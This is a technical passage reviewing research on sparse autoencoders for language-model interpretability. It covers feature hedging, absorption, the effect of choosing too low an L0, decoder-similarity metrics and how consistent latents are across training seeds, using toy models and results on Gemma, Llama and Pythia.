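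| Relation | $u$ present when $t$ is present | $u$ present when $t$ is absent | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | $t$ alone |
| Parent ($t$) and child ($u$) | 20% | Never | $t$ and about a quarter as much $u$ |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | $t$ and some $u$ with a weak L1 penalty, $t$ alone with a strong one |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | $t$ minus some $u$ |

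A short calculation shows where these patterns come from. Suppose the latent has an activation of 1 when $t$ is present and 0 otherwise. Let $q_1$ be the probability of $u$ when $t$ is present, and $q_0$ its probability when $t$ is absent. When $t$ is absent, the SAE outputs only its constant offset, the decoder bias $b$. The squared error is lowest if this equals the average of those inputs, so $b=q_0u$. When $t$ is present, the output is $b+d$, where $d$ is the latent's decoder direction, and it should equal the average input $t+q_1u$. Therefore

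$$d=t+(q_1-q_0)\,u.$$

If the features are independent, $q_1=q_0$ and the latent has no component along $u$, but the bias does. In the trained SAE, the bias pointed along $u$ with a length of 0.2, although the data had no constant offset. By the same calculation as before, always adding 0.2 of this usually absent feature lowers its average squared error from 0.20 to 0.16. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso compare the bias to a latent that is always on. Every feature is then like a child of the bias, so the bias picks up part of any feature that has no latent.

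The bias also explains the negative case. It adds $0.2u$ to every reconstruction. When $t$ is present, $u$ occurs only 10% of the time, so this is too much and the latent subtracts the excess.

The formula gives the correct sign in all four cases but understates the mixing, with 0.2 instead of about a quarter for the parent and child. It is based on a fixed activation, whereas a trained latent can respond more strongly when $u$ is also present. The latent's encoder therefore acquires roughly the same mixture as its decoder.

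A stronger L1 penalty helped only when the features were positively correlated. There, a component of $u$ in the encoder makes the latent fire on some inputs that contain $u$ alone, which the penalty discourages. The latent was mixed at an L1 weight of 0.001 and, according to the paper, clean at 0.1. (By the formula, the decoder should still contain a trace of $u$ at 0.1, because the features still occur together more often than chance.) In the hierarchical case, the child never appears without its parent, so a mixed latent fires no more often than a clean one and the penalty doesn't discourage mixing. With negative correlation, the component of $u$ is negative, which doesn't make the latent fire more often either.

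When the researchers gave the SAE a second latent, it recovered both features perfectly in the positively and negatively correlated cases, even at an L1 weight of 0.001. Correlation therefore causes hedging only when the SAE has too few latents. With parent and child features, a second latent leads to absorption instead.

An earlier blog post on *Feature Hedging* describes a larger test with 20 features and five latents. The latents mainly learned the five most common features, as intended, but each latent also contained components of the features that had no latent of their own. Making those features more common increased the mixing.

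### Why the mixture lowers the error

A small example that can be solved exactly shows the trade-off. Its numbers are calculated, not experimental. Suppose a parent feature $p$ is present alone on 30% of inputs and with its child $c$ on 10%, and the remaining 60% are empty. The SAE has one latent, whose encoder and decoder share a direction $v$ of length one. There is no bias and no L1 penalty.

The latent's activation on an input $x$ is $v\cdot x$, and the squared error is $\lVert x\rVert^2-(v\cdot x)^2$. The average squared length of the inputs is $0.3\times1+0.1\times2=0.5$, so the expected error is

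$$0.5-v^{\top}Mv,\qquad M=\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0.1\\0.1&0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal of $M$ contains the frequency of each feature, and the other two entries both contain how often the two features occur together. The error is lowest when $v$ is the top eigenvector of $M$, the direction that $M$ stretches most. This eigenvector is about $0.96p+0.29c$, with an eigenvalue of 0.430.

| Input | Probability | Squared error, $v=p$ | Squared error, best $v$ |
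|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 0.3 | 0 | 0.084 |
| $p+c$ | 0.1 | 1 | 0.445 |
| Expected error | | 0.100 | 0.070 |

The mixed latent introduces a small error on the common input but greatly reduces the error on the rare one. Squaring penalises large errors disproportionately, so mixing lowers the overall loss. The same method gives a child-to-parent ratio of 0.24 for the toy model in the first table, close to the ratio of one quarter that the trained latent learned.

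*Feature Hedging* plots the loss for these probabilities with no L1 penalty and with a weight of 0.1, and reports the minimum in the same place. The earlier post solves the problem in general and finds that the latent matches the parent exactly only if the child never appears. When the child is rare, its share of the latent is small, roughly the probability that both features appear divided by the probability that the parent appears alone. When the child is common, the latent approaches an equal mixture of parent and child. If the two probabilities in the example are swapped, the best direction is about $0.76p+0.65c$.

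Hedging may matter little for very general features, which have many children. Suppose a parent has $n$ equally common children, one of which is present whenever the parent is, and their directions are all perpendicular. The best decoder for a latent with a fixed activation is then the parent plus $1/n$ of each child. The child components have a combined length of only $1/\sqrt n$, or about 0.03 for a thousand children. In real data, however, a few common children can dominate, and directions that several children share do not average out.

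If squaring causes hedging, a loss without the square should favour the clean latent, at least when the parent is often present alone. It does in the worked example, where the average unsquared error is 0.100 for the pure parent and 0.154 for the mixture. The blog post uses this idea in a training method called snap loss, which starts with the squared error and switches to the unsquared error partway through. With snap loss, the single-latent SAE recovered the right feature in all three cases where it had hedged.

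Snap loss failed when many features were strongly correlated, and when the parent never appeared without at least one of its 14 children. Many real hierarchies have the second property. For example, every word that starts with S is also some particular word.

### How hedging differs from absorption

Hedging and absorption can both involve a parent and a child, and both produce latents that combine features, but they are close to opposites.

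| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The pressure for sparsity | The squared reconstruction error |
| Which features have latents | Both | Only one |
| Effect of a wider SAE | Worse | Better |
| Encoder and decoder | Affected differently | Affected about equally |
| Relation needed | Parent and child | Any correlation, positive or negative |

They even push the parent's encoder in opposite directions. Absorption subtracts the child's direction, while hedging adds it.

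A narrower SAE dictionary has less absorption but more hedging. Matryoshka SAEs have the same problem because their inner dictionaries are narrow. The balance Matryoshka SAE tries to make the two effects cancel. Widening the dictionary doesn't completely eliminate hedging, since *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* also links hedging to an L0 that is too low.

Hedging affects the encoder and decoder alike, so comparing them does not reveal it. Zhang and colleagues, however, define hedging as a mismatch between the two. They examined one latent for each of 50 families of concepts in an SAE on Pythia-160M and found a median cosine similarity of 0.94 between encoder and decoder. They concluded that hedging did not explain their results on semantic families. But a hedged latent in the original sense would also have a high similarity, so the measurement does not rule hedging out.

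### Measuring hedging in language models

Researchers cannot compare SAE latents with a language model's true features, so Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso look for hedging by adding latents. If an old latent contains part of a missing feature, that part should disappear once the feature has its own latent. They start with an SAE of $L$ latents and extend a copy of it with $N$ more. They then train both SAEs on the same additional tokens, so that the new latents are the only intended difference.

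Let $\delta_i$ be the decoder direction of old latent $i$ in the extended SAE minus its direction in the other one, with all directions scaled to length one. The hedging degree is

$$h=\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\lVert P_{new}\,\delta_i\rVert-\lVert P_{rand}\,\delta_i\rVert\Big),$$

where $P_{new}$ keeps only the part of a vector that the new latents' decoder directions can build, and $P_{rand}$ does the same for $N$ random directions. A positive value means that the old latents moved along the new ones more than along random directions.

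The measure uses decoders to exclude absorption, which changes the parent's encoder but not its decoder. The random baseline is there because any small change will partly line up with any set of 64 directions by chance.

The main experiments used L1 and BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with Llama-3.2-1B as a second model. Each SAE was trained on 250 million tokens, then 64 latents were added and it was trained on another 250 million. Widths ranged from 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging degree was far higher in narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell steeply as width increased but never reached zero.

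Other settings mattered less. A very low L0 seemed to increase hedging somewhat in BatchTopK SAEs, and the layer made no large difference. BatchTopK SAEs appeared to hedge more than L1 SAEs. The researchers suggest that the L1 penalty removes some of the mixing between positively correlated features, as it did in the toy model.

The earlier post reports a related experiment on the same layer, with an SAE that grew from 64 to 512 latents in steps of 64. As the theory predicted, much of the change in the old latents lay within the space spanned by the new ones (about 40–50%, compared with about 2% for 64 random directions). The share fell as the SAE grew.

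The steep fall in hedging degree is harder to interpret because the researchers always added 64 latents. That is a 50% increase for an SAE with 128 latents, but only 0.1% for one with 65,536. The first 64 features missing from a tiny dictionary are also likely to be common and important, while those missing from a large one are rare. The metric therefore measures how much an SAE hedges towards the features it would learn next, rather than towards all the features it lacks. At a width of 8,192, hedging degree kept rising until the researchers added about 250 latents, so its absolute value has little meaning. They chose 64 as a compromise near the middle of that curve.

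Random directions may also be too easy a baseline. Decoder vectors presumably concentrate in the directions where activations vary most. If the old latents drift for unrelated reasons, they are likely to drift in those directions too, and so overlap with the new latents more than with random vectors. Training both versions on the same tokens reduces this problem but may not remove it. Latents from a separately trained SAE would be a stricter baseline.

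Ordinary feature splitting could also raise the score. If a new latent took over Mondays from a general weekday latent, the general latent would presumably move away from the Monday direction, and this would count as hedging under the metric. Whether that label is correct depends on whether "weekday" is a feature in its own right or only a summary of seven others, and the metric provides no way to tell.

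A measure that needs no retraining would be more useful, because extending every SAE takes a lot of compute. The decoder bias looked promising, since it collects missing features in the toy model and should shrink as those features gain latents. On Gemma-2-2B it shrank at first but began to grow beyond roughly 2,000–4,000 latents. In Gemma Scope SAEs it generally decreased with width, but it was also much smaller at low L0, which the researchers could not explain.

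### The stylesheet latent

In one example of what the metric detects, the researchers trained an L1 SAE with 8,192 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, then added a single latent and continued training. The new latent, latent 8192 (numbering starts at zero), began to fire on the parts of web pages that load CSS, the code that controls a page's appearance.

They then looked for the old latent that had lost the most along the new direction. This was latent 3094, which fires on "rel", an HTML attribute that describes how a linked file relates to the page. Pages use it mainly to link CSS files, but also for other files, such as icons.

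The pair fits the theory well. Loading a stylesheet is one kind of link, so "rel" looks like a parent feature and CSS like its child. Before the child had its own latent, the parent's latent apparently contained part of the child feature. But the researchers picked the most affected of 8,192 latents and inferred the relationship by reading examples, so the case illustrates hedging but doesn't show how common such clear pairs are.

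### Hedging and the gap between latents and probes

*Feature Hedging* cites work by Kantamneni and colleagues in which SAEs did worse than simple linear probes at detecting concepts, even when the probes had very few training examples. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso suspect that hedging is one of the core reasons, but they did not measure how much of the gap would close without it.

The toy models suggest that the damage would depend on the type of correlation. A latent that mixes a child feature into its parent still fires on the same inputs as a latent without the child, so it detects the parent just as well. It would be worse for steering, where researchers add a latent's direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour. Adding this latent's direction would also add some of the child. With positive correlation, the latent can fire when only the wrong feature is present. With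 negative correlation, it responds more weakly when both features are present and might miss some of those cases. One small component would rarely change whether a latent fires, so poor detection probably requires many of them to add up. The researchers expect this to happen in language models, where each latent may contain small components of many missing features.

The direct way to check whether hedging matters is to remove it and test the SAE again, and snap loss was an attempt to do this. On Gemma-2-2B, SAEs with 32,000 latents scored no differently on SAEBench when trained with snap loss than with the usual squared error, across five seeds and several L0 values. According to the earlier post, hedging may be too small to notice, or it may be so large that snap loss cannot remove it, as happened in the toy model with strong correlations. The null result therefore doesn't show whether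 hedging matters.

There are few independent tests of feature hedging. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (September 2026) lists the hedging paper as a preprint without peer review. The closest later test, *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), has the same first author as the hedging paper. It uses artificial data with 16,384 known features and SAEs with 4,096 latents, so most features have no latent of their own. The best SAE detected the features with an F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for linear probes. The features are linear directions by design, so the gap must come from the SAEs and their training.

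Increasing the correlation between features in this data raised the explained variance and lowered F1, as expected from hedging. But the data also contains hierarchies and overlapping directions, so absorption and interference could account for much of the gap. F1 fell only slightly, which suggests that extra correlation alone does limited harm to detection, at least at the strengths tested.

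## Mixed latents when too few may fire at once

In August 2025, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reported in *Sparse but Wrong* that even an SAE with a latent for every feature mixes correlated features if its L0 is lower than the average number of features present in an input. They call this average the true L0, and they consider the mixing a version of feature hedging, although the hedging described so far comes from having too few latents.

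A lower L0 gives a sparser code and a less accurate reconstruction. If the paper is right, an L0 that is too low also changes what the latents represent. Most researchers had treated the choice among reasonably low values as a matter of preference.

### Starting from the correct answer

The smallest toy model has five perpendicular features in a 20-dimensional space. Each is present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others, which are uncorrelated with one another. The SAEs have five latents and use BatchTopK, which allows a fractional L0.

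At an L0 of 2, the SAE learned all five features perfectly. At 1.8, the latents for features 1 to 4 each contained some of feature 0 but did not mix with one another. Training at 1.8 started from the correct solution and moved the SAE away from it, so bad starting weights cannot explain the result.

Negative correlations made the four latents contain a negative amount of feature 0 instead. Stronger correlations produced more mixing, and without correlation there was none. Mixing also grew as L0 fell, and below an L0 of 1.7 the latents barely resembled the features. The pattern was the same but noisier when the features' directions overlapped slightly.

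The negative components may be the bigger problem in practice, because most topics in language rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of Harry Potter. Steering with this latent would also push the model away from Harry Potter, and the opposite of a feature's direction may not represent anything in the model. They suspect this helps explain why steering with SAEs has had disappointing results, but they did not test it.

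### Too low and too high

A larger model has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. The most common feature is present on about a third of inputs and the rarest on 5%. The SAEs have 50 latents.

| L0 of the SAE | What it learned |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixes features, and those for common features are the worst |
| 11 | All 50 features |
| 18 | Many correct latents, and others that mix features |

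When L0 is too high, there are several ways to reconstruct the input perfectly and the loss does not favour the correct one, but when L0 is too low, the loss favours a wrong one. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, an earlier post on the same problem, describes a severe case in a model where one feature is positively correlated with 19 others and the true L0 is about 5. At an L0 of 4, the SAE had no separate latent for that feature and had spread it across all the other latents.

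Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also changed L0 during training. One SAE started at an L0 of 20 and another at 2. Both moved gradually to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 steps and stayed there for another 5,000. The SAE that started at 20 learned the correct features, but the one that started at 2 still had many incorrect latents at the end, apparently because it was stuck in a local minimum. Longer training might have corrected more of them, since it had only 5,000 steps at the correct L0. Still, the result suggests that anyone who doesn't know the correct L0 should start high and lower it.

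### Why training prefers the wrong dictionary

The researchers built an SAE with the 50 correct directions and let it use an average of five latents per input. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with mixed latents. The correct dictionary has to leave out about six of the eleven features in an average input, and each omission adds roughly 0.8 to the error. A mixed latent recovers part of what is missing, because the presence of one feature is evidence about which others are present.

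Two theorems in the paper's appendix generalize the argument. Both assume perpendicular features, one latent per feature, shared encoder and decoder weights, and no biases. Theorem F.1 shows that if two features sometimes occur together and the SAE can activate only one latent at a time, the SAE with the lowest expected error mixes the features. Theorem F.2 covers any number of features in a TopK SAE. If a latent sometimes fires while another feature is present but left out, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum, so some small change to it lowers the error.

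The proof adds a small amount $\varepsilon$ of the omitted feature $f_j$ to the latent for $f_i$, then rescales the latent's direction to length one. Suppose both features have strength 1 when present. If both are present but only latent $i$ fires, the error is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{1+\varepsilon^2},$$

and if $f_i$ is present alone, it is

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{1+\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the first error falls from 1 to 0.80, while the second rises from 0 to only 0.01. This much mixing lowers the average error even if $f_i$ appears alone almost 20 times as often as the two appear together. A smaller $\varepsilon$ would lower it for even rarer combinations.

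The theorems do not quite match the experiments, however. F.2 requires only that the features sometimes occur together, so it predicts a positive mixture even when their correlation is zero or negative. The trained SAEs showed no mixing when the correlation was zero and negative mixing when it was negative. According to a remark after the proof, the direction of the mixing follows the correlation, but the formula has no term that could reverse its sign. This is likely because the theorem leaves out the bias. In the one-latent models of hedging, the bias supplied the average amount of a missing feature, and the latent only had to correct for the correlation. The theorems therefore show pressure to mix, but the toy experiments are a better guide to what the mixture looks like.

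The numerical example for F.1 also overlaps with absorption. In it, the first feature appears alone with 40% probability, both features appear together with 40% probability, and the second never appears alone. The correct dictionary has an expected error of 0.4, and the paper's mixed one about 0.15. But the second feature is a child of the first here, and a dictionary with one latent for the parent and one for the sum of the two would have no error. The child's latent under absorption is this same sum, and absorption also becomes more common at low L0.

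### The problem with sparsity-reconstruction plots

Papers that propose a new type of SAE usually compare it with older types by plotting reconstruction error against L0. The type with the lower error at a given L0 counts as better. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso drew this plot for the 50-feature model and included the SAE with the correct directions. At every L0 below 11, the correct SAE had a higher error than the trained one.

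The contrast is greatest at an L0 of 1, where the trained SAE's latents barely correspond to the true features. *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, a companion post to the paper, points out that a researcher who saw only the plot would conclude that the correct SAE was clearly inferior. The standard comparison could therefore lead the field to reject a training method that found a language model's true features.

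This criticism applies when L0 is below its true value. At the toy model's true L0 of 11, the trained SAE and the correct one were identical, so the plot would not have made the correct SAE look worse. But nobody knows the true L0 for a language model, so a reader cannot tell which part of a published plot to trust.

### Decoder similarity as a guide to L0

To find the right L0 without knowing the true features, the paper proposes a measure called decoder pairwise cosine similarity. For an SAE with $h$ latents, it is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions:

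$$c_{dec}=\frac{2}{h(h-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\cos(d_i,d_j)\right|.$$

The average $c_{dec}$ should be close to zero if latents don't mix features and the features are nearly perpendicular. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their directions become more alike. Suppose two latents have unit-length directions that are perpendicular except for components $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$ along a shared feature. Their cosine similarity is $\gamma_i\gamma_j$, so components of 0.3 in each give a similarity of 0.09. Latents mix features when L0 is too low and when it is too high, so $c_{dec}$ should be lowest at the true L0.

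In the 50-feature model, it was lowest at 11 across five seeds. JumpReLU SAEs gave broadly the same result and tended to settle near the correct L0 over a wide range of sparsity weights.

A rise in $c_{dec}$ at low L0 could come from absorption as well as hedging. If "short" and "snake" both absorb "starts with S", their decoders are $p+c_1$ and $p+c_2$, with a cosine similarity of 0.5. Some features may also have similar directions in the language model itself. In Gemma Scope SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* found that each latent's nearest neighbour was much closer than it would be among random directions. In some of these SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a similarity above 0.97. So few near-duplicates would hardly change an average over all pairs, but a large family of related features could.

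### Results on Gemma and Llama

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens and used three seeds for each L0. They compared $c_{dec}$ with the results of *k*-sparse probes on more than 100 classification tasks.

On Llama, $c_{dec}$ had a clear minimum, as in the toy model. On Gemma, it rose sharply at low L0 but was almost flat over a wide range of higher L0. In both models, the bend just before the sharp rise was at an L0 of around 200, and the probes did best at about the same L0.

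On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with a billion training tokens, $c_{dec}$ was lowest at an L0 of around 200 for BatchTopK SAEs and about 250–300 for JumpReLU SAEs. Probing performance again peaked near the bend. The F1 scores of the 16-latent probes were mostly between 0.78 and 0.84, so a poor choice of L0 lowered F1 by a few percentage points. At high L0, JumpReLU SAEs did much better than BatchTopK SAEs.

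The match with probing is encouraging but loose. The theory predicts that $c_{dec}$ reaches a minimum at the true L0, but on Gemma the probing results match a bend that the researchers located by eye. They acknowledge that $c_{dec}$ is better at ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low than at identifying the best one. They also tried to minimise $c_{dec}$ automatically during training, which worked in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

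The best L0 also depends on the test. In the first-letter experiments, single latents did best at an L0 below about 100, not 200. A 16-latent probe can combine latents that each detect part of a concept, so it may benefit from a higher L0.

This affects the paper's claim that most SAEs in use have too low an L0, which rests on a survey of open SAEs on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents. Most of the surveyed SAEs had an L0 below 100. The comparison value of 200–250 comes from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, but the survey covers SAEs of different widths on many models. The survey shows that researchers commonly choose L0 values that did poorly in these probing tests, but not how many of the SAEs are too sparse.

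### Is there one true L0?

The researcher chooses the true L0 in a toy model, but the number of features present in a language model presumably varies from token to token. BatchTopK and JumpReLU can accommodate this variation, but TopK cannot, so a *k* that is right on average may be too low for many inputs. If five features each had an independent 40% chance of being present, the average would be 2, but 32% of inputs would contain three or more. By Theorem F.2, training would still favor mixing features in a TopK SAE with *k* = 2, even though its L0 was correct on average.

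*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) describes a related problem with TopK. A latent can stop firing because other latents outrank it, even if the evidence for its feature remains. Two other designs let the number of active latents depend on the input. *AdaptiveK* (2025) sets this number with a linear probe that estimates the input's complexity, while *SoftSAE* (2026) learns it during training. In SoftSAE, the number correlated closely with the complexity of both text and images.

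Different latents may also need different L0 values. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma, most decoder directions overlapped less with typical activations than at 200, which suggests less mixing. But a separate group had very large overlaps. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this L0 was too high for some latents and too low for others, and that JumpReLU works better because each latent has its own threshold.

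The right L0 also depends on the SAE's width. With only 25 latents for the 50 toy features, $c_{dec}$ was lowest at an L0 near 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features present at once. Some mixing remained even at that L0 because the SAE had too few latents to represent every feature. An SAE trained on a language model probably never has a latent for every feature, so its "true L0" is the number of active features that a dictionary of its width ought to represent.

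A commenter on *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* asked what the goal should be if a model has a nearly infinite number of features, most of them very rare. The reply was that L0 concerns only the features present at once, which are hopefully few. This addresses rare features but leaves open how to count weak ones. The toy features are easy to count because each is either absent or has a strength close to 1. If a language model represents many features weakly, the count depends on how strong a feature must be to count as present.

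Later work on synthetic data suggests that the correct L0 is not sharply defined, and that using it is not enough to recover the true features. In *SynthSAEBench*, also by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, the true L0 is 34 and the SAEs have a quarter as many latents as there are features. Raising L0 increased recall but reduced precision, and an L0 of 25 seemed to work well for most SAEs, which fits the idea that SAEs with fewer latents need a lower L0. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) found that for four of five SAE types, latents detected their features less well as L0 rose from 15 to 45, while their directions matched the true ones equally well or slightly better. No single L0 was best on both measures. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four SAE types recovered only 7–9% of the true features even though their settings matched the data.

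A theorem about the lowest loss also does not guarantee that training reaches it. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on synthetic data with parent and child features. None recovered the full dictionary or merged the features as the theory predicts. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but about ten times too many latents fired, and most were far from any true feature. This looks more like the failure that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found at high L0.

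Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) provide the most direct independent support in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They trained TopK SAEs on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. As they increased the width from 512 to 131,072 latents, they also raised *k* from 32 to 128. The best latent for words starting with "a" first became less accurate, as usual with feature splitting, and then recovered. The dip disappeared when they gave the narrow SAEs the same *k* as the widest ones, so too low a *k* may have caused much of the splitting.

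They also compared the decoder directions of latents for different prefixes, such as "ap" and "ad". The median cosine similarity was 0.144 at a width of 32,768 and 0.008 at 131,072. The wider SAE also had twice the *k*, so either change could explain the drop. In their simulations, choosing the right *k* mattered, though there was "some flexibility". Peng and colleagues predict that Anthropic's large SAEs are also too sparse. Retraining them with a weaker sparsity penalty could test this.

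## The dispute over whether seed dependence can be removed

Researchers have drawn two conclusions from the disagreement between seeds. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, not a list of the features the model truly uses. They think that space can be usefully divided into categories in many ways, and that each category can contain further categories. On this view, disagreement between two runs is not a sign that something went wrong.

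Four months later, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argued in *Position* that much of the disagreement between runs is avoidable, and that researchers should report agreement between runs as routinely as reconstruction error. Their reasons are mostly practical. If a retrained SAE has different latents, someone has to interpret them all again. If a company shares an SAE trained on private data, outsiders cannot inspect the data, but they can have more confidence in a latent that reappears in several runs. Stitching and steering also assume stable latents.

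They reply to Paulo and Belrose that even if a decomposition is only useful, it is more useful when its parts are stable. That seems right, but it leaves open how stable SAEs can be and what stability would prove.

### A score for agreement between runs

Song and colleagues measure agreement with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which they take from research on separating mixed signals. For dictionaries $A$ and $B$, where $A$ has $n$ latents and $B$ has at least as many, it is

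$$\text{MCC}(A,B)=\frac1n\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\cos\left(a_i,\,b_{\pi(i)}\right)\right|,$$

where $\pi$ gives each latent in $A$ a different partner in $B$. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best matching, as before. If both dictionaries come from training runs, the score is the pairwise dictionary MCC, or PW-MCC. If one of them contains the true features of artificial data, it is the ground-truth MCC, or GT-MCC.

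PW-MCC differs from the share of latents that two runs have in common because it averages decoder similarity without a threshold and ignores the encoder. In the earlier matching example, the two invented SAEs have three latents each, with decoder similarities of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.25. Their PW-MCC is 0.63, but only one of the three latents counts as shared.

### When a sparse code is unique

To explain why runs could agree, Song and colleagues turn to dictionary learning, an older field that studies how to recover a dictionary from data. When a dictionary has more directions than the space has dimensions, there are many ways to write the same vector. Limiting the number of active latents can remove this ambiguity. A dictionary $A$ meets the spark condition at sparsity $k$ if

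$$Af=Af'\;\Rightarrow\;f=f'$$

for any two codes $f$ and $f'$ with at most $k$ active latents each. In other words, two different sparse codes never produce the same vector.

The name comes from an equivalent form of the condition. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of directions. The condition holds exactly when the spark is greater than $2k$, because the difference between two codes with $k$ active latents each can involve up to $2k$ latents. A dictionary with latents for "blue", "square" and "blue square" has a spark of at most 3. It fails the condition at $k=2$, since either the combined latent or the two separate ones can represent a blue square.

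The theorem that Song and colleagues adapt concerns a dictionary with $d$ latents. There is a set of $k\binom{d}{k}^2$ sparse codes with the following property. Suppose two dictionaries $A$ and $A'$ both meet the spark condition, and both reproduce every vector made from these codes exactly, with at most $k$ active latents each. Then

$$A'=APD,$$

where $P$ reorders the latents and $D$ rescales them. The two dictionaries are the same in every way that matters.

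The theorem requires exactly sparse inputs, zero reconstruction error, the spark condition and enough varied data. Song and colleagues argue that training a TopK SAE encourages all of these. TopK limits the number of active latents, and the loss pushes the error towards zero. They also prove that the spark condition holds if the encoder can recover every sparse code from its decoded vector. If two different codes gave the same vector, the encoder would have to return both, which is impossible.

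Most of this does not hold for real activations. TopK makes the SAE's code sparse, but it cannot make the activation itself a sum of *k* features, and every SAE on a language model leaves some error. The data requirement is also enormous. With 16 latents and *k* = 3, the formula gives 940,800 examples. With 16,384 latents and *k* = 20, the settings of one SAE that Song and colleagues trained on a language model, it gives roughly $10^{133}$, while that SAE was trained on 500 million tokens. However, the formula gives a sufficient number of examples, and far fewer may be enough.

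The condition on the encoder is a more basic problem. An ordinary encoder computes each latent's value from the dot product of its encoder direction with the input. To recover latent $i$ correctly whatever the value of latent $j$, the encoder direction of $i$ must be perpendicular to the decoder direction of $j$. This must hold for every pair of latents, which is possible for at most $m$ latents in a space of $m$ dimensions. So when *k* is at least two, an SAE with an ordinary encoder and more latents than dimensions cannot meet the condition exactly. Its dictionary may still have a large enough spark, but this proof cannot establish that. The theory explains how agreement is possible but does not predict how much agreement a real SAE should have.

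### Tests with known features

Song and colleagues tested the argument on artificial data with 16 features in an 8-dimensional space. Each of the 50,000 inputs contained three randomly chosen features with random strengths. SAEs with 16 latents reached a GT-MCC of 0.97 with TopK and 0.63 with ReLU and an L1 penalty. Across five seeds, PW-MCC rose along with GT-MCC during training and ended close to it. They take this as evidence that PW-MCC can stand in for GT-MCC when the true features are unknown.

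By a rough calculation, two random dictionaries of 16 directions in eight dimensions would score about 0.6 after the best matching, so the score of 0.63 is little better than chance. Random directions are often similar to one another in so few dimensions. In Pythia's 768 dimensions, the same calculation gives about 0.15, so scores from the two settings are not comparable.

Agreement fell when the number of latents did not match the number of features.

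| True features | Latents | GT-MCC | PW-MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Song and colleagues attribute the gap in the first row to different runs learning different latents when several match the same feature well. Part of the gap may also come from the metrics, because GT-MCC averages over the best 80 latents and PW-MCC averages over all 160.

In the second row, the SAE cannot represent every feature. Language-model SAEs are probably closer to this case, since they seem to have fewer latents than the model has features. A 20-dimensional version of the same test gave similar scores, 0.74 and 0.62, where random directions would score roughly 0.66 and 0.53.

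Features of language also differ greatly in how common they are. To imitate this, Song and colleagues divided 800 features into ten clusters and made some clusters much more frequent than others. In an SAE with 80 latents, the number of latents representing a cluster grew roughly as the cluster's frequency to the power 1.4. A cluster twice as common as another therefore got about 2.6 times as many latents, and the SAE recovered its features better. In a larger simulation, with 400,000 features and 1,000 latents, the latents that fired more often agreed better between runs.

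The researchers also varied *k* in a model with 40 features, eight of which were present in each input. GT-MCC was highest at *k* = 8 and fell faster below this value than above it. They recommend trying several values of *k*, monitoring PW-MCC, and erring toward a higher *k*. But the inputs also had eight dimensions, so any eight independent directions could reproduce any input. The dictionary could not meet the spark condition at *k* = 8, and the peak may reflect the number of dimensions as much as the number of features in each input.

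### Results on language models

In their main experiment, Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the residual stream after layer 8 of Pythia-160M, using 500 million tokens and three seeds per setting. They also trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with two seeds. For each type of SAE, they tried several sparsity settings and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC.

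| SAE type | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka (BatchTopK) | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| P-annealing | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU with L1 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

These scores are far above chance, so two runs can learn dictionaries with much in common. But in the TopK SAEs on Pythia, the latents that fired least often had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners, compared with 0.96 for the 33 that fired most often.

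Similar directions also tended to have similar meanings. A language model described each latent, and a language model then rated the similarity of matched latents' descriptions from 1 to 10. Ratings averaged 8.3 for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 and 1.7 for pairs below about 0.11. About 83% of all matched pairs were in the top group. Only 20 pairs per group were rated, but the trend is clear.

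### Why the rankings of TopK and L1 conflict

Song and colleagues found TopK the most consistent type of SAE and ReLU with L1 the least. But on GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found that L1 SAEs shared more latents between seeds than TopK SAEs did. The experiments differ in several ways, so the results may not contradict each other.

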